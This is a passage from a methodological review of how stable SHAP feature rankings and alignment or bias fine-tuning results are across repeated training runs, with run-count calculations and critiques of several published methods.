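Caraker and colleagues found unstable SHAP rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets, and recommend averaging the SHAP values of at least 25 models. If two features' values differ by Δ on average, and the difference has a standard deviation of σ between training runs, averaging *M* models puts the features in the wrong order with probability Φ(−√*M* Δ/σ). Keeping this probability below 5% takes 2.71σ²/Δ² models, which is three if Δ equals σ and 68 if Δ is a fifth of σ. With 25 models, the probability is below 1% only if Δ is at least 0.47σ, so closer pairs are best reported as tied.

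They also propose using five models to find the unstable pairs of features. Their test calls a pair unstable if the average difference is less than 1.96 standard errors. That threshold is too low for five models, because two features with equal average values would pass as reliably ordered about 12% of the time instead of 5%. Their procedure also changes only the seed, so the average can still depend on the hyperparameters and the data.

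Averaging takes a lot of compute for language models. Maeda and Lu report several days per model, so 25 runs would take two months or more on the same equipment. A developer who wants the average to describe the model in use would also have to deploy all 25 models and run all of them for every prediction.

If *s* is the standard deviation between runs and the values are roughly normal, the 95% interval for a token's average SHAP value is ±2.5*s* with three runs, ±1.2*s* with five and ±0.7*s* with ten. A user who plans to retrain the model needs a wider interval, about ±3.0*s* with five runs, because the next run has its own random error. Both intervals cover only what the researcher varied, so intervals from five seeds at one learning rate don't apply to another learning rate.

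*Partial Order in Chaos* ranks one feature above another only when the trained models agree on their order. With only a few runs, some of that agreement is accidental. Five runs will all put two equally important words in the same order one time in 16. A 20-word text has 190 pairs of words, so if all the words were equally important, about 12 pairs would appear to have a reliable order. With ten runs, the average would be less than one pair. But requiring all ten runs to agree also discards some real differences. If each run has a 95% chance of ordering a pair correctly, all ten will agree only about 60% of the time. The method therefore suits users who are willing to miss some real differences to avoid reporting false ones.

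Bootstrap methods refit the model on resampled data. The RoSHAP score of Xiang and colleagues is

$$(1-P_0)\,\frac{m^2}{s}$$

where *P*₀ is the share of refits in which a feature gets no credit at all, *m* is the median of its total credit in the other refits, and *s* is the standard deviation of the total over all refits. Xiang and colleagues argue that the totals are roughly normally distributed, so that ten refits can often replace 1,000 at about a hundredth of the cost. Their proof assumes that a feature's SHAP values for different cases are independent. That is doubtful, because all the cases in a refit share one model, and a model that relies heavily on a feature will tend to give it more credit in many cases at once. They also kept the hyperparameters fixed in their simulation.

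*A Machine Learning Approach for Predicting 30-Day Hospital Readmission*, an applied study of patients with diabetes, describes a simpler version of this method. It retrains a model on 100 bootstrap samples and counts how often each feature ranks in the top ten by SHAP value. The study treats the features that recur as reproducible clinical drivers of readmission. The refits can show that models trained on similar samples of these patients keep using those features, but they can't by themselves show that the features actually drive readmission.

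Another approach is to build explanations into the model's calculations. Madsen and colleagues trained Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion weights that splits its output into contributions from named concepts and a remainder. They argue that this addresses the arbitrariness of explanations because every run would use the same list of concepts and add up contributions in the same way. As with their masking method, two runs could still differ, and retraining the model would show by how much.

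This approach works fully only if it begins before fine-tuning, and Madsen and colleagues expect weaker guarantees if a developer introduces it later. They labelled over a trillion tokens of text with a library of more than 33,000 concepts. Steerling-8B scores within about 10% of the average for models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training.

### Alignment results in repeated runs

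Some recent studies of alignment, which aims to make models behave as their developers intend, have repeated their fine-tuning. In *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States*, Jeliński, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) measured how fine-tuning changes a model's associations with social groups. They took neutral sentences about a group, such as people going to the park, and scored whether the model's internal representations of them were closer to those of positive or negative sentences. To compare models, they described each sentence by its similarity to 1,000 fixed reference sentences. The bias shift is the fine-tuned model's score minus the original model's, and a negative shift means the group moved towards the negative sentences.

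They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B using three seeds on harmless examples and three on a deliberately harmful dataset. The average shift was 0.291 for the harmless data and −0.051 for the harmful data, each with a standard deviation of 0.003. The choice of data changed the measure by more than 100 times the standard deviation. Three runs give an imprecise estimate of the standard deviation, but even if the true value were 0.019, the top of its 95% confidence interval, the effect of the data would be 18 times as large. A rank test would reveal little about this large effect, since its *p*-value on these runs would be 0.10.

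This stability does not carry over to individual words. The measure averages 50 sentences for each group. If the seed affected each sentence independently, a standard deviation of 0.003 for the average would correspond to about 0.021 for a single sentence, seven times as large. SHAP values for single words in a single text are not averaged this way, and Jeliński and colleagues did not compute them.

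The results depended more on the training method and the model. The bias shift was significantly correlated with changes in the models' actual answers in 15 of 18 combinations of three benchmarks, three model families and two training methods (full fine-tuning and LoRA). The correlation was significant in all six combinations for Llama. For Gemma, a smaller model, it was significant on all three benchmarks with full fine-tuning but on only one with LoRA. The test with three seeds used only Llama, so it is unclear whether the measure is equally stable in Gemma.

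*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) varied part of the data as well as the seed. It reports averages and standard deviations over three runs that differed in data order and subsampling, and its qualitative conclusions held in all three. This is somewhat stronger evidence than changing the seed alone would provide, but agreement on the direction of an effect is little evidence of its size.

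Other measures of bias vary much more, including some of Itzhak and colleagues' cognitive bias scores. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* found that differences between groups of speakers also depended on the seed. On one of its measures, the standard deviation across six seeds was 0.19 for gender, 0.28 for ethnicity and 1.22 for accent. Detecting a difference of 0.5 between two systems would take three seeds per system for gender, five for ethnicity and 94 for accent.

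Those numbers are rough, because six runs give only an approximate standard deviation. They also depend on the training conditions. The comparison for ethnicity needed five seeds with 460 hours of speech but only one with 960 hours, so enough runs for one project may be too few for another.
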